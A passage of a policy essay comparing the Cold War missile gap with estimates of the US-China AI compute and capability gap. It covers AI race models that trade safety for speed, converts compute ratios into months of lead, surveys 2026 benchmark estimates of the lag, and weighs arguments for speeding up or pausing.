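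Aerial and satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap in 1961. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had already told reporters in February that he saw no gap. In March President Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. It is hard to say how many of these were built because of the supposed gap, since Eisenhower had started the programme and the Air Force wanted even more. But McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

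### Where the comparison with AI compute holds

The White House made a similar mistake in December 2025, when it treated an estimate of Huawei's capacity as a forecast of its output. In both cases, some of those discussing the estimate stood to gain from a high one. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and Nvidia benefits if officials think Huawei can replace it.

Analysts also still compare figures that measure different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares 8,840 exaflops at the leading American AI labs with a Chinese target of 300 and finds a gap of roughly 30 times. The American figure takes each H100 as 4 petaflops, which is its FP8 speed with the zero-skipping shortcut. China's target probably used FP32. At that precision the same American chips would provide somewhere between 150 and 1,100 exaflops, depending on which arithmetic units one counts, so the gap could be less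 than four times or even not exist at all. (The American lead in AI compute was real, but this comparison is poor evidence for it.)

CSIS expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, and thinks Washington might learn of a major Chinese advance one or two years late. Such a delay is possible for a new chipmaking method but less likely for total compute, because much of China's supply depends on foreign companies whose sales and shipments leave records. No equivalent records existed for Soviet missiles, and errors about Chinese compute have been smaller as a result. The CIA's 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles was 18 times too high. The Commerce Department's 2025 count of Chinese chips was about four times too low, and the White House's figure of a "few million" 910Cs was perhaps seven times too high.

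Outsiders can also test what China builds with its compute. Many of its best models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. American officials do, whereas their Cold War predecessors could not test Soviet missiles this way.

The two cases differ most in how Washington responded. Overestimating the Soviet Union led it to build more missiles, while overestimating Huawei helped persuade it to sell H200s to China.

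### A race in which safety costs speed

The supposed missile gap wasted money and raised tensions, but building a missile was not itself very likely to cause a catastrophe. Some researchers worry that building powerful AI could be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analysed a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is:

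score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the team's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that all goes well and a 30% chance of a disaster that hits everyone equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the others get 1 minus their "enmity". With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

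Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The average risk of disaster depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and the risk is zero.
- If each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, and the risk is 33%.
- If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk is 42%.

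In the last case the laggard gains nothing from the leader's success, so it takes no precautions. This limits the leader's safety level to the size of its lead. If the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6, because the laggard would be less willing to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any information the teams have is correct, but the example can also show the effect of a mistake. Suppose the leader makes the missile-gap mistake and thinks it is only 0.2 ahead when it is really 0.8 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk is 80% when it could have been 20%. If the leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is 0.8 ahead, it takes so many precautions that it loses to a laggard that took none, and disaster is certain. In this example, overestimating a lead is worse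 than underestimating it.

These numbers are not forecasts. The model assumes a single winner and a single moment of victory, and the teams cannot negotiate. Luck plays no part once the teams have chosen, since the highest score always wins.

### When better information helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They keep the same trade-off for two states but let the weaker one sometimes win. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1's chance of winning is:

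e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here *m* is the race's "decisiveness". If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If it is very high, the better performer almost always wins, as in the older model. For example, a performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10.

With an enmity of 1, each state's best safety level is 1 ÷ (*m* × the rival's chance of winning), up to a maximum of 1. If both states know both capabilities, the risk of disaster is:

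| Leader's lead in capability | Risk when *m* = 4 | Risk when *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 58% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% |

States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they cut corners to win if they learn they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so making capabilities public is safer than having each state know only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, where the danger of near-ties outweighs this benefit.

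The authors expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology extends an existing one, and much less so when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. AI partly fits both descriptions. Developers know that more compute usually makes a better model, but a new training method can overturn an advantage in compute. If the AI race is not very decisive, accurate public estimates of Chinese compute should make it safer.

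Emery-Xu and colleagues give the historical example of Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would not have supported the American atomic bomb project had he known Germany would fail to build one. But correct information doesn't always end a race, as Kennedy's 1961 request to Congress shows.

A bigger gap does not always mean less danger. In an earlier model by Stafford and others, as described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a bigger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A related paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, concludes that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous one. It finds that when the prize for leading is large, such rivals can avoid a race only if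 the gap is neither too large nor too small.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. If the winner gains enough, fear of coming second can lead both sides to deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be. In that case, better estimates of the gap would make little difference.

### Converting a compute ratio into months

In all these models a lead means being closer to finishing, which is not the same as having more chips. A compute ratio converts into time only if one assumes that compute alone determines progress:

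lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

If the compute used to train leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, a tenfold gap equals about 19 months of growth. The United States hosted about eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2025, which would equal 17 months. Including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces the gap to about fivefold, or 13 months.

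The measured lag is much shorter. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only 2.3 times.

Epoch AI's data also include models that scored about the same despite very different amounts of training compute. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 139.3. Grok 3, released a month later by the American company xAI, took nearly 90 times as much compute and scored 138.7. Under the formula, that ratio would mean a three-year lead for xAI. The result is partly a fluke, because DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason step by step before answering and the version of Grok 3 compared seems not to have had that training. But compute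 is an unreliable guide to capability even between American companies. xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than OpenAI's GPT-5 despite using, by Epoch AI's estimate, more than seven times as much compute.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was level overall with an American model from December and, on cybersecurity tasks, with one from February.

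The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap, with leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). Other estimates are percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays one from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports about 3%. The newest figure is from Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

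| Source | Date in 2026 | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March | 2.7% | Best model from each country |
| CAISI | May | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas |
| DeepSeek | April | 2 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests DeepSeek chose |
| Epoch AI | January to May | 4 months | Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6% | Chinese and American models |
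| CAISI | July | 6 months | GLM-5.2, overall |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models, cybersecurity |
| China Daily | October | about 3% | Top models from each country |
| Ahmed | November | up to 9 months | Possible future lag |

The percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's 2.7% compares scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference between scores means little. With top scores of around 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. That is close, but voters often judge short, easy questions on which both models do well.

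CAISI's scale works similarly, and a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek put the gap at two months and CAISI put it at eight, mostly because they used different tests. On competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test could hardly show a gap. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

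*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one set of benchmarks for all models gives a misleading history. On an old test, the gap seems to close as every model approaches 100%, but a new test can make it reappear.

Reasonable assessments of the gap between Chinese and American AI can differ widely, as they did for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It trailed only the two newest American models in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models at cybersecurity.

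All these estimates measure the gap by public release dates. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer, China will seem closer without having improved.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

Followers have an easier job than leaders. They know which methods worked, can read published research, and needn't repeat the experiments that failed. They can also distil a better model by training on its answers. Anthropic argued in 2026 that Chinese labs have kept up by distilling American models on a large scale and exploiting loopholes in export controls, and that a lack of compute holds them back. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says distillation helps make China an even faster follower.

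Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the whole industry uses distillation and that Washington is treating a normal practice as theft. How much distillation contributes matters more here than whether it is theft, but nobody outside the labs can measure that contribution well. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, since a developer can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. A small lag is therefore weak evidence that China could soon overtake the United States.

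The time gap and the compute gap could also diverge further. CSIS argues that China can gather enough chips to match today's training runs but will struggle when a single run needs millions of them. Ahmed cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the lag may grow.

### Arguments for speeding up and slowing down

People who want to build faster usually cite a small gap. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek's success showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for lighter regulation and more infrastructure. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four allies, warned that AI capable of crippling governments was months away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models was part of the reason for the urgency.

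A large gap can be a reason to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it to learn to understand AI models before building much more powerful ones. Armstrong and colleagues' model follows the same reasoning, in that a bigger lead allows more safety.

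Measuring that lead in compute is dangerous. Rhodium Group forecasts that strict enforcement would give the United States a 12-fold compute advantage in 2027. The formula converts this to a lead of 21 months, about what Amodei hoped for, but most recent estimates of the actual lag are four to eight months. A government that paused for a year because of the compute ratio could lose its lead halfway through the pause.

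An American pause in AI development might not erase the US lead over China as fast as the length of the lag suggests. If Chinese labs stay close mainly by copying, a pause would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. If they stay close through their own research, each month of pause would shorten the lead by about a month. The lag could be the same length in either case, so supporters and opponents of a pause need evidence about how Chinese labs keep up.

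In the debate over chip sales, both sides cite small gaps and large ones. Anthropic takes China's closeness as a reason to tighten controls, since compute is the remaining constraint. The officials who approved the H200 treated Huawei's supposed closeness as a reason to sell. McGuire cited a very large gap in chip production to argue against the sales, because imports would add so much to what China could make. Supporters of the sales could cite the large American lead as a reason not to worry about a few hundred thousand chips. The case for or against a sale depends on how much it would change the gap, not on the gap's size.

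Each of these arguments also assumes that both countries have the same goal. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government, and are not aiming for human-level AI. JPMorganChase similarly describes the United States as betting on having the best models and China as betting on using AI most widely. Clancy and Naugle warn that an arms race might follow if governments focus on their power relative to a rival's. If Chan is right, Washington could start one by racing toward human-level AI, which Beijing isn't mainly pursuing, although Beijing's priorities could change if it saw the United States pulling far ahead.
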